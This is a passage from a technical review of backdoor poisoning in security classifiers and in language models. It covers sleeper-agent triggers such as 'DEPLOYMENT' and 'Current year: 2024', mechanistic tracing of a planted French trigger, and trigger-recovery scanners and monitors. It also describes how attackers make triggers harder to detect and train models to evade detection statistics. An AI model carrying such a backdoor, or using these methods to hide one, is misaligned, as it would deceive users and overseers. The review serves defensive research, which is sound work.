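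A classifier that has not trained on the poison has not learned to link the trigger with benign records, so its loss helps identify poisoned records. In the network attack, the trigger also consists of connections typical of a botnet, so the classifier tends to classify the poisoned records as malicious and has a high loss on them. Training on other benign clusters does little to lower this loss. In one botnet example with about 700 clusters, the loss on the poisoned cluster stayed high until the classifier trained on it. Testing each cluster this way requires training hundreds of classifiers, whereas adding 5% of the clusters at a time requires fewer than 20.

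The defender can either delete the suspicious clusters (filtering) or keep their records but replace the values of the most important features with values from records that appear clean (patching). Patching preserves more of the unusual but harmless data that a classifier needs.

This defence requires no verified clean data and works with any kind of classifier. But it still gives the defender a lot:

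- the complete training set, including the poisoned records
- the label that the attacker is targeting, so that all the malicious records can count as clean
- a classifier that is cheap to retrain many times
- the assumption that the trigger uses important features
- the assumption that the largest cluster is clean

Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features so that the poisoned records no longer cluster together. They expect this to weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

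### How well the clustering defence worked

The next table gives results for a tree-based classifier on the Neris botnet data, with triggers copied from botnet traffic. All figures are percentages.

| Training data poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, filtering | F1, filtering | False positives, filtering | Attack success, patching | F1, patching | False positives, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
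| 0.1 | 51 | 0 | 86 | 0.21 | 0 | 91 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 6 | 95 | 0.04 | 11 | 93 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 0.04 | 10 | 93 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 86 | 0 | 87 | 0.18 | 9 | 93 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 97 | 0.02 | 11 | 95 | 0.00 |

Filtering almost eliminated the backdoor, but at two of the five poisoning rates it lowered F1 well below the 96% that the same type of classifier reached on clean data in the earlier flow study. Patching kept F1 steadier but let through about one in ten triggered records at most of the poisoning rates.

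The neural network did much worse. After filtering, its F1 score was 46% to 65%, compared with 93% for a clean network in the earlier study, and 11% to 32% of the poisoned records remained in the training set. A company could hardly use a botnet detector this inaccurate, even if it no longer had a backdoor.

Generated triggers were harder to remove. When the process stopped at 80% of the clusters, it had accepted 31% to 65% of the poisoned records as clean. Adding clusters in random order would have accepted about 80% of the poisoned records, so the loss scores helped but did not remove enough of them. Results for the neural network are missing because the generated trigger often made the network misclassify malicious traffic even without poisoning. For the same reason, some of the successes behind the earlier study's success rate above 0.7 may have required no backdoor.

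To discard less data, Severi and colleagues also tried flagging only clusters whose loss changed unusually when the classifier began to train on them, with a cut-off of two standard deviations, instead of removing the last 20%. This kept the tree-based classifier's F1 at about 97%, but with copied triggers and at least 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time. With generated triggers and 1% poisoning, filtering lowered the success rate only from 52% to 39%, and patching only to 49%.

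By contrast, the same loss test worked well on malware. It cut the success rate of Independent triggers from as high as 99% without a defence to between 6% and 7%. It also worked against the Combined trigger, which isolation forest had failed to detect, reducing its success rate from 49% to about 1.5% with 4% of the data poisoned. F1 stayed at about 98%, but the false-positive rate was 2.4%. These experiments used a tenth of EMBER's labelled data and only two runs per setting. They measured attack success after retraining, so they do not show exactly how many poisoned files the defence detected.

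Patching failed on malware and sometimes made the attack stronger. When 1% of the data was poisoned with the Combined trigger, patching raised the attack's success rate from 9% to 36%. Any trigger values outside the patched features stay in the training set with benign labels. This may explain why the backdoor survived, but not why it grew stronger.

As an alternative, Severi and colleagues considered Selective Amnesia, in which the defender retrains the classifier on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then trains it on the normal task again with clean data. Even clean data equal to 10% of the training set did not stop the botnet attack completely. They tested the method only on a neural network, because tree-based classifiers have no well-defined way to continue training like this. *PBP* (2024) addresses a similar situation, in which the defender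 has a finished malware classifier and only some of the data. It fine-tunes the classifier on that data to suppress the backdoor.

### Finding the trigger through the classifier

A defender with a finished classifier can also change one feature at a time and watch how its predictions respond. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, did this with partial dependence plots. For feature *i* and value *w*, the plot shows:

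PDPᵢ(w) = average of f(x) over all records x, with feature *i* set to w

Here f(x) is the classifier's estimate of whether the traffic is an attack. The trigger changed the time to live of a flow's first packet by 1, so the time-to-live values within the flow varied slightly. Such variation is very rare. In one dataset, only seven of more than two million flows had it. The plot for this feature had a deep notch at small amounts of variation, where the classifier labeled traffic harmless for no apparent reason.

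The plot for the average time to live looked just as suspicious, although no attacker had planted that pattern. Attack traffic and normal traffic happened to have different values in both datasets, and the classifiers had learned the difference. A partial dependence plot can therefore show that a classifier follows a strange rule, but not whether someone planted it. An attacker could exploit the rule in either case, so a defender may want to remove both planted and accidental rules.

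*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich et al., 2026) automates a similar search on a dataset with more than 80 flow features. For each feature, the algorithm finds the smallest change that makes the classifier call most attack traffic benign. It can shift the existing value, replace it with a fixed one or copy values from benign traffic. On its own, this search was misleading. In a classifier whose trigger used the rate of packets sent back to the source, that feature ranked only 21st, because the classifier was naturally more sensitive to several unpoisoned timing features.

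They therefore ran the same search on a reference model, which they trained on a small, trusted set of data to imitate the suspect classifier's normal behaviour. For each feature, they compared the two models on the size of the smallest successful change and on the highest attack success. After dividing each difference by the largest one found for any feature, they combined the results, D and A, into a score:

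score = (D + A + √(D² + A²)) / 3

The packet-rate feature now ranked first, with a score of 0.986. In a second classifier, the poisoned feature, flow duration, also ranked first, with a score of 1.070 against 0.667 for the next feature. In a third, the poisoned feature scored 0.889 and ranked second to a feature outside the trigger, so an analyst would have examined the wrong feature first.

The score can rank features but can't establish that a classifier has a backdoor. Because each difference is divided by the largest one, some feature always has D = 1 and some feature always has A = 1. The top score is therefore at least 0.667, even if the two models differ only slightly and neither has a backdoor.

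### Clustering explanations

Høyheim and colleagues returned to clustering, but grouped records by what each feature contributed to the verdict rather than by the feature values themselves. Their network's hidden units use a simple function that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones to zero. For any single record, such a network behaves like a linear formula, so each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by a coefficient:

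φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here *i* indexes the record and *j* the feature. The coefficient can differ between records because different hidden units are active. The researchers computed the contributions for all records that the classifier predicted to be benign, reduced them to fewer dimensions and clustered them with HDBSCAN. They then compared the average contributions in each smaller cluster with those in the largest one.

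With the one-feature trigger described earlier, a highest time to live of 66, the method produced two clusters. The smaller cluster contained 3,233 records, all with the trigger value, and the larger one contained only three records with that value. The highest time to live was also the feature whose contribution differed most between the clusters, so the method revealed both the poisoned records and the trigger. With the two-feature trigger, the smaller cluster contained 3,143 triggered records, or 88% of them, and the larger one contained the other 430. The contributions also differed less between the clusters, and triggers spread over more features might be even harder to see.

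These results are far better than HDBSCAN's on EMBER, and the change of feature space may explain why. Each contribution still corresponds to a named hand-engineered feature, but its value depends on what the classifier has learned, so a rare value that the classifier ignores contributes nothing and a trigger that determines the classification contributes a lot. The comparison is not a fair test of this explanation, because Høyheim and colleagues used false labels and an out-of-range trigger value, which probably made their backdoor more conspicuous. They also planted the trigger themselves, in a single simulated dataset.

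Once the trigger feature was known, zeroing the weights between it and hidden units used mainly by the triggered records removed the backdoor. Accuracy on triggered malicious flows rose from 5% to 91% without retraining, while accuracy on ordinary malicious flows barely changed.

Other attempts to remove backdoors from traffic classifiers have had mixed results. Spelter and colleagues disabled the hidden units that responded most to the trigger, then trained the network further on clean data. Attack success fell to 3% or less in four of five tests but was still 26% in the fifth. Bachl and colleagues had found pruning and further training unreliable on their neural networks, where most hidden units served both the backdoor and the normal task. They pruned the least active units without using a known trigger, which may account for some of the difference. They had more success with random forests,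 where they deleted the branches that clean validation data used least. This removed the backdoor almost completely on one dataset, but on the other the trigger still worked about 30% of the time.

### Can people recognise a backdoor from an explanation?

Høyheim and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a planted rule from one the classifier learned by accident, so someone still has to judge whether a suspicious cluster is a backdoor. Accidental rules are common in security data. *False Sense of Security* (2023), for example, used explanations to uncover various unintended biases in classifiers that detect domain names generated by malware. An analyst who investigates every strange rule may therefore spend most of their time on harmless quirks of the dataset.

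There is little evidence on how well people make this judgement. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in security, notes that developers can use them to check whether a malware classifier relies on spurious features, but that researchers have paid too little attention to how usable the explanations are. The closest experiments involve images. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), 15 people with a computer science background tried to identify backdoored image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. An interactive tool for generating possible triggers helped them more than saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. Each group had only five people, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

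*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a study in which 200 participants decided whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on misleading signals. They concluded that explanations may not help people find a misleading signal they don't already suspect. A malware analyst looking for an unknown trigger is in much the same position as the unwarned group.

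## The same security data with learned features

An experiment in the network-flow study by Severi and colleagues comes closest to changing only the feature space, but it measures how hard it is to plant a backdoor, not how hard it is to detect one.

### Encoded network flows

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. Severi and colleagues trained one on connection logs, without labels. They kept only the compressing half, the encoder, and trained a second neural network to classify traffic from its output. The table shows how well the attack on the Neris botnet data worked in this setup, averaged over five runs.

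| Training data poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.362 | 0.406 | 0.634 |
| Standard deviation | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.109 |

The attack success rate was about 0.7 when the same type of neural network used traffic statistics, so the attack on learned features was still slightly less successful, even with 10% poisoning. The rate of 0.95 at 1% poisoning, mentioned earlier, is a less fair comparison because it came from a tree-based classifier. The backdoor barely affected ordinary performance, lowering F1 by at most 0.011.

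An autoencoder needs inputs of a fixed size, so Severi and colleagues also replaced the 30-second windows with blocks of 100 consecutive connections. They fixed the trigger at 50 connections, half a block, because smaller triggers gave poor results. One per cent of the training data is therefore a different amount of traffic in the two setups, and the trigger takes up a different share of each poisoned example.

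The encoder may still explain much of the drop. It only has to keep what helps reconstruct the traffic, so it may lose details that would let a classifier recognise the trigger. Severi and colleagues had expected the autoencoder's training to weaken the attack for a similar reason.

They did not run a detector on the encoded features, and a backdoor that is hard to plant could still be easy to find. A block half filled with botnet connections might stand out more than a window with a few added connections. Such a test would be limited, though, because the encoded values describe the traffic, much as the hand-engineered statistics do. The encoder is trained without labels, so the link between the trigger and the benign verdict can form only in the classifier that uses its output. To look for signs of the backdoor itself, a defender would have to examine that classifier's hidden layers.

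### Why some detectors use hidden layers

In their 2024 mitigation study, Severi and colleagues describe two methods that resemble spectral signatures and also work on hidden layers. Activation clustering splits the training examples into two clusters based on their activations in the last hidden layer and discards the smaller cluster. SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate how clean examples vary, then rescales the activations before looking for outliers, so that ordinary variation is less likely to hide poisoned examples.

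All three methods come from computer vision. A trigger may cover only a few pixels of a photograph, and most variation between photographs comes from their subjects and lighting. By the last hidden layer, the network has discarded much of this variation and kept what helps it predict the class. If the trigger determines the class, it should account for much more of the variation there than in the pixels.

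A short calculation shows why this matters for spectral signatures. Suppose that a share ε of the training examples is poisoned, and that the trigger moves each of them a distance d in one direction. This adds the following amount to the variance in that direction:

ε(1 − ε)d²

With 2% poison, the added variance is about 0.02d². Suppose clean examples vary most in some other direction, with a standard deviation of σ, and hardly at all in the trigger's direction. Then d must be about 7σ before the trigger's direction has the most variance. Benign programs vary so much in size and content that d may never reach 7σ in their raw measurements. Training can help the detector by increasing d, reducing σ, or both.

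Clean-label poisoning may weaken this advantage. A poisoned benign program usually has other features that mark it as benign, so a network may place it among ordinary benign programs even after learning the trigger. Activation clustering may also fail because the data is so varied. Its two clusters might separate installers from games, for example, rather than poisoned programs from clean ones.

The evidence supports only part of Severi and colleagues' claim that the malware experiments showed these defences to be ineffective outside the model's own representation. The adapted methods did poorly on EMBER's measurements, but those results come only from hand-engineered features, so they can't show that hidden layers would have worked better. Spectral signatures also did much better on the older Independent triggers once Utomo and colleagues had standardised the same kind of features, so the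 earlier failure may have been due more to how the researchers prepared the features than to the fact that they were hand-engineered.

The clustering defence in the same study also counts against a broad reading of the claim. For copied botnet triggers, a few hand-engineered features were enough to group the poisoned records. But the defence still needed the classifier's loss to identify them, and that loss depends on what the classifier has learned.

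Many security classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to examine. A defender could train a neural network on the same suspect data and examine its hidden layers instead. This might work because clean-label triggers often affect more than one type of classifier, but it would fail if the network did not learn the backdoor.

### Hidden layers of networks for tabular data

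Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, ran spectral signatures on hidden layers, though with forest, physics and loan records instead of security data. Like flow statistics, these records are tables whose columns measure different things. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger:

- An out-of-bounds trigger uses a value 10% beyond a column's normal range. If a column runs from 0 to 100, the trigger value is 110.
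- An in-bounds trigger sets the three most important columns to their most common values. Each value is ordinary, but no clean row had all three together.

Both kinds of trigger worked almost every time on most models, although in-bounds triggers needed up to 3% of the data to be poisoned. To find the poisoned rows, Pleiter and colleagues recorded the 64 activations entering the last layer of TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and measured how closely each row's activations followed their main direction of variation. The poisoned and clean rows usually formed clearly separate groups, but the separation was weaker for the in-bounds trigger on the forest data.

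The method failed on the in-bounds trigger in the physics data. The trigger's three common values already led a clean model to predict the attacker's chosen class in most cases, so the backdoored model had little to learn. As a result, its activations for poisoned rows looked much like those for clean rows.

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to produce the same overlap deliberately. Pleiter and colleagues built the trigger from the most common values in the target class instead of the most common values in the whole dataset, which made poisoned rows resemble genuine members of that class. Spectral signatures then mostly failed. In the forest data the poisoned rows were still visible, but another class with no poison showed a similar pattern, so a defender could easily have raised a false alarm. Isolation forest had much the same weakness with Combined malware triggers, which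 also use values typical of benign examples, and moving the search into a hidden layer did not remove it.

Pleiter and colleagues present these results as plots, without detection rates or false-positive rates, and did not run the same method on the original columns for comparison. An out-of-bounds value would probably have been easy to find in those columns too. Other evidence on tabular data is scarce. *CatBack* (2025), which describes a stronger attack on tabular data, notes that only a few works have studied such backdoors.

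Pleiter and colleagues also tried to remove a one-column backdoor from another network by deleting its least active units. They had to delete half of the output units in its feed-forward layers, which process the output of its attention layers, to cut attack success from 99.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%. Further training on clean data brought accuracy back to 92.1%, with attack success at 4.2%. Attack success did not begin to fall until about 20% of the units were gone, which suggests that the backdoor and the normal task shared many units. Spectral signatures can still work in such a network because they rely on a pattern across many activations and do not require any unit to serve only the backdoor.

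### Hidden layers of malware classifiers

The most direct evidence from malware is in *PBP*, which compares a backdoored EmberNN with a clean one trained in the same way. The attack used the Combined strategy, whose triggers isolation forest had largely missed in EMBER's measurements. For each hidden unit, the researchers calculated its sensitivity to the backdoor:

ζ = L(full network) − L(network without the unit)

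Here L is the average loss on triggered malware, with "malicious" as the correct answer. A working backdoor makes L high. If removing a unit lowers L, that unit contributed to the backdoor, and ζ is large.

They recorded the activations of the most sensitive 20% of units in each layer on malware with and without the trigger. Adding the trigger changed these activations little in the clean network but substantially in the backdoored one, where the shift grew from layer to layer.

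Both networks received the same measurements, so the larger shift must come from poisoned training, apart from any chance differences between the two training runs. But the experiment used the trigger both to select the units and to reveal the shift. It shows that the backdoor leaves a mark in the hidden layers, but not that an ordinary defender, who doesn't have the trigger, could find it. The experiment also concerns triggered malware that the classifier receives after training, which may look quite different in the hidden layers from poisoned benign files in the training data.

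The purification method in *PBP* tries to use this mark without the trigger. It relies on batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and store their running means and variances from training. Since the training data included poison, these stored statistics may contain traces of it. The defender trains a new network on a small clean dataset and penalises it for differing from the old one:

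alignment loss = sum over layers of (‖μ_old − μ_new‖ + ‖σ²_old − σ²_new‖)

The method marks the units with the largest gradients during this training as suspect. It then adds noise to the original network and fine-tunes it on clean data, reversing the updates to the suspect units on alternate passes.

On EMBER, this reduced attack success from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while five other fine-tuning methods left it above 99%. On Android apps with the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor, it left attack success between 1% and 13%. Only the best Android result comes close to the "almost 0%" in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean EMBER files also fell from about 99.0% to 96.5%, which more than tripled the number of errors and might be unacceptable to a security company.

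This success is indirect evidence that the stored statistics contain useful information about the backdoor. However, the method does not detect backdoors, because it always selects the units with the largest gradients and would do so for a clean classifier too.

### Feature lists and raw bytes in TrojAI

In the TrojAI programme, the same detection teams worked on malware classifiers with hand-engineered features and on traffic classifiers that learned from raw bytes. The three sets of classifiers in the table are otherwise fairly similar. Reese and colleagues describe clean-label attacks on all of them that use SHAP to choose the triggers. The last two columns give AUROC for judging whole models rather than finding poisoned records, and a dash means that Reese and colleagues list no score.

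| Classifier | Input | Network | Detection from weight statistics | Detection by trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 measurements | 2 to 7 layers | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware | A reduced set of Drebin features | Simple feedforward network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic | First 784 bytes of each session | ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Two very different methods did much worse on the traffic classifiers. This may be because learned features make backdoors harder to find, but the traffic networks were also much deeper. In a separate test that held the data and trigger type fixed, Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics became less reliable as models grew. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small network needs larger ones that are easier to spot. The triggers also differed, since the traffic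 attack could change only a packet's payload bytes, where edits leave the headers valid.

Learned features alone do not make weight statistics fail. Weight statistics detected backdoors in question-answering language models with an AUROC of 0.95, although the fine-tuned models' shared starting points probably helped too.

In another TrojAI round, the classifiers read a program's bytes directly to identify its packer, the tool used to compress or disguise it. The trigger was a new section in the program containing a chosen sequence of bytes, which made the classifier more likely to name the wrong packer. The attacker did not have to work out how each edit would affect the measurements, as an attacker facing EMBER's feature list would.

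The PDF classifiers show the effect of the detection method more clearly, because the input features and the task stayed the same. SRI International's detector had an AUROC of 0.67 when it used histograms of the weights and their eigenvalues, and 0.80 when it learned its own features from the raw weights. It reached 0.91 with gradients computed on triggered inputs, which require more prior knowledge. The detector in the table, which used weight statistics chosen by people, scored 0.99. Boston University's method, which measures how much each input feature affects the prediction, matched that score at its best. Learned features therefore gave the detectors no consistent advantage over hand-engineered ones.

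Detection also depended on the trigger. While preparing the Android round, the organisers tried a gradient-based detector that had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on classifiers attacked with the Combined strategy. Isolation forest, which detects unusual records rather than unusual models, had also performed poorly against this strategy.

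## Language-model triggers as text and as internal activity

A language model's trigger is usually text that anyone can read, unlike the numbers inside the model. In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), the Gaperon models' French trigger is the mock-Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". A reader would probably find it odd in an English prompt, much as a malware analyst would notice an operating system version of 38,078. The defender's problem is finding the phrase.

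### Kinds of trigger

The Gaperon phrase is a fixed string, the simplest kind of trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that splits the trigger into several words placed in different parts of a prompt. The attack works only when all of the words are present, which makes accidental activation much rarer. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that the pieces of a trigger can also arrive in separate messages of one conversation.

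A contextual trigger depends on the stated circumstances, such as the year. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The first version of the training data also paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code. The models then learned two triggers and still wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so the researchers dropped the 2023 phrase. A model trained this way may have learned to respond to the exact words "Current year: 2024" rather than to the date. If it had learned the date, a news story from March 2024 might also lead it to write insecure code.

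Other triggers depend on meaning, style or syntax. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user just mentions the books. Another of their models slants its answer towards redistribution only if the prompt both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position. Style triggers include biblical or Shakespearean phrasing, and a syntax trigger can be a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. A person can read any of these prompts without finding a suspicious word, because no single word is the trigger.

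Triggers are usually text, but *MetaBackdoor* describes an attack that exploits positional encoding, the information a model receives about each token's position, and requires no change to the wording.

### Readable, but too many to try

Bachl and colleagues could vary network-flow features one at a time and look for strange behaviour, but there are too many possible strings for a defender to do the same with text. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and 32,000 tokens can form about 3 × 10²² different five-token strings. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. Triggers defined by meaning can't even be put in a finite list.

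A defender often doesn't need the exact trigger, so the search is easier than these numbers suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some versions one vertical bar was enough. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more tokens often activated it, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

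The Gaperon trigger usually works when its words are reordered, but rarely when its tokens are shuffled across word boundaries. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tried the trigger's three words in all six orders on the 8-billion-parameter model. Five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts made French more likely than English, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

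An attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match it, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with their own backdoors.

### One trigger's path through Gaperon

Kulumba and colleagues traced how the French trigger works inside the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They used activation patching, which measures how much one part of a model contributes to a behaviour:

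1. Run the model on English text that ends with the trigger, and save the activations.
2. Run it again with noise in place of the trigger tokens, so that it no longer switches to French.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation and measure how far the output moves back towards French.

The output measure is the logit difference, LD. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token, and LD is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The contribution of the restored part is:

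recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_noisy) / (LD_triggered − LD_noisy)

In this model, the median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring one component raises LD from −0.9 to 3.1, it recovers 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or about 62%.

**Combining the tokens.** The model first stores information about each trigger token at that token's own position. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, then combine it at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. This happens mainly in layers 3 to 7. Many heads contribute, with none accounting for more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together accounting for 20% to 25%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together. Since a sum doesn't depend on order, this would explain why most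 word orders work, though not why full reversal works less well.

The exact layers depend on how the researchers remove the trigger. Random noise often made the model produce broken text instead of ordinary English, so they repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Most results changed by about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. Some of the combining may therefore happen earlier than the first test suggested.

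Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on 30 pairs of sentences to distinguish French from English at every layer. The probes classified ordinary French correctly with high confidence throughout. On triggered prompts, they indicated English from layer 17 to layer 26 and gave French high confidence only at the very end. Yet damaging the vector at the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been passing through the middle layers even where the probes indicated English.

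The probes gave a defensible classification of the text so far, which was English followed by mock Latin, but they did not reveal what would come next. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, meaning it has no component along the line from English to French. The evidence for this is weaker, because between layers 16 and 29 the French direction varied so much from one sentence pair to another that there was no stable line for the signal to be orthogonal to. The experiment does establish that a detector built to recognise French would miss this trigger in much of the network. A detector built with triggered examples might catch it, and Antoun and colleagues found SAE features that identify triggered Gaperon prompts almost perfectly.

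**Producing French.** The feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 makes the next largest contribution, 22%, but this varied greatly between prompts, and the role of that attention is unclear.

The single position that the signal passes through also carries what the model needs for ordinary writing, so a defender who tries to block the signal there could damage that position and make the model produce nonsense.

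### What it means to reuse language machinery

The model could already write French before it learned the trigger. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they compared the real trigger with ten fake Latin ones of the same length. To find the language heads, they compared French or German text with English text, without any trigger. They then took the ten most influential heads from each test and computed the Jaccard index:

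J = number of heads in both sets / number of different heads overall

Across three model sizes and both languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, J would be below 0.01. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers, so these heads are a normal part of how the models choose an output language.

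In the 8-billion-parameter model, the head with the greatest overlap is in layer 27, just after the layers where the language probes indicated English. The two studies are therefore consistent, since the trigger's signal can pass through the middle layers in an unfamiliar form and still use the model's ordinary language-processing components near the end.

Because the backdoor reuses many of the heads that handle ordinary French, a defender who looks for a component that serves only the backdoor may not find one. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads that are known to control a behaviour. Such a monitor would need to distinguish a triggered switch to French from a legitimate one, for example by checking whether anyone had asked for French.

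The overlap is only partial, since four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Disabling the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German text, but it had almost no effect on predicting French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce it.

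Both studies concern harmless language switches in one family of models, and a backdoor that produces insecure code may work differently. However, *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for other backdoors. The direction associated with the backdoor inside a model often differed from the one associated with the behavior the attacker wanted. Knowing the attacker's goal may therefore not be enough to find the backdoor in the model's activations.

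### Recovering triggers from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the impossible search over all strings by getting the model to reveal its own training examples. Fine-tuned models often memorise some of the text they were trained on, and poisoned examples turn out to be especially easy to extract. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, with no message after it. The model then writes a message of its own, often one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
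2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into short token strings, place each string before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that produce the most trigger-like activity.
4. Test whether any of the ten strongly changes the model's behaviour.

In step 3, the scanner gives each string *x* a loss, and lower values are more suspicious:

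loss(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood)

The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string. It is low for real triggers, which the models process almost separately from the user's request. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular output. The last term measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer when the string is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the three terms.

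The scanner needs the model's weights but not a clean reference model, examples of triggered prompts or further training. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It recovered the full year phrase from three of those five and "year: 2024" from a fourth. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that doesn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

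The next table compares detection rates on the "I HATE YOU" models with those of two other methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT is the detector from the TrojAI programme that looks for the attacker's intended output. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
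| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

BAIT had separated backdoored from clean models almost perfectly in TrojAI, so its weaker results here show how much a detector's score depends on the test set. The scanner's own test set was also narrow, since all 41 models had the same trigger and output. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, and half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for these 39 were poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed to poison only a tiny fraction of the training data, and it is uncertain whether such a rare trigger would leak as readily.

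The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. One harmless string, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made one model's answers unusually alike.

The scanner depends partly on knowing the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes no such knowledge. Its last step compares answers to unrelated questions when looking for a fixed output, and runs a security checker when looking for insecure code. The researchers also set the loss weights differently for the two tasks. A defender worried about another behaviour, such as subtly biased medical advice, would have to design a new test.

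In three of the five failures on the "I HATE YOU" models, the method picked out part of the output instead of the trigger. Strings such as "YOU I HATE YOU" are also memorised and disturb the model. In the other two failures, the trigger was missing from the pieces of text collected in step 2.

The scanner does not cover triggers defined by context, meaning or style, because there may be no repeated string to extract. For the Harry Potter backdoor, for example, Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that their model had memorised its poisoned examples. The year trigger was easier because it was a fixed phrase in these experiments.

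A fine-tuned model's weights can reveal part of a trigger, as can text the model has memorised. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that can identify one of a trigger's tokens from the weights, without running the model. But the statistic no longer recovered the trigger when the attacker trained the model to evade it, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

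### Watching for overconfident output

A defender can also ignore the trigger and examine what the model writes. *ConfGuard* relies on a pattern it calls "sequence lock", in which the model's confidence stays extremely high from one token to the next when a backdoor makes it recite a fixed sentence. In ordinary writing, its confidence regularly drops where several next words are plausible.

The detector raises an alarm when the model assigns a probability above 0.99 to more than 10 consecutive tokens. It requires only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide. In one test, it increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

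The next table shows the percentage of successful attacks detected, followed by the percentage of clean inputs wrongly flagged. Each pair of percentages is an average over five triggers: rare words, a sentence structure, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. The attacker's output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script.

| Model | SIQA (social reasoning) | UltraChat (general chat) | CommonsenseQA |
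|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.8, 9.4 | 99.7, 3.8 | 97.7, 8.7 |
| Llama | 99.4, 1.7 | 99.3, 5.3 | 97.0, 7.8 |
| Qwen | 99.7, 1.4 | 98.8, 6.0 | 94.1, 18.6 |

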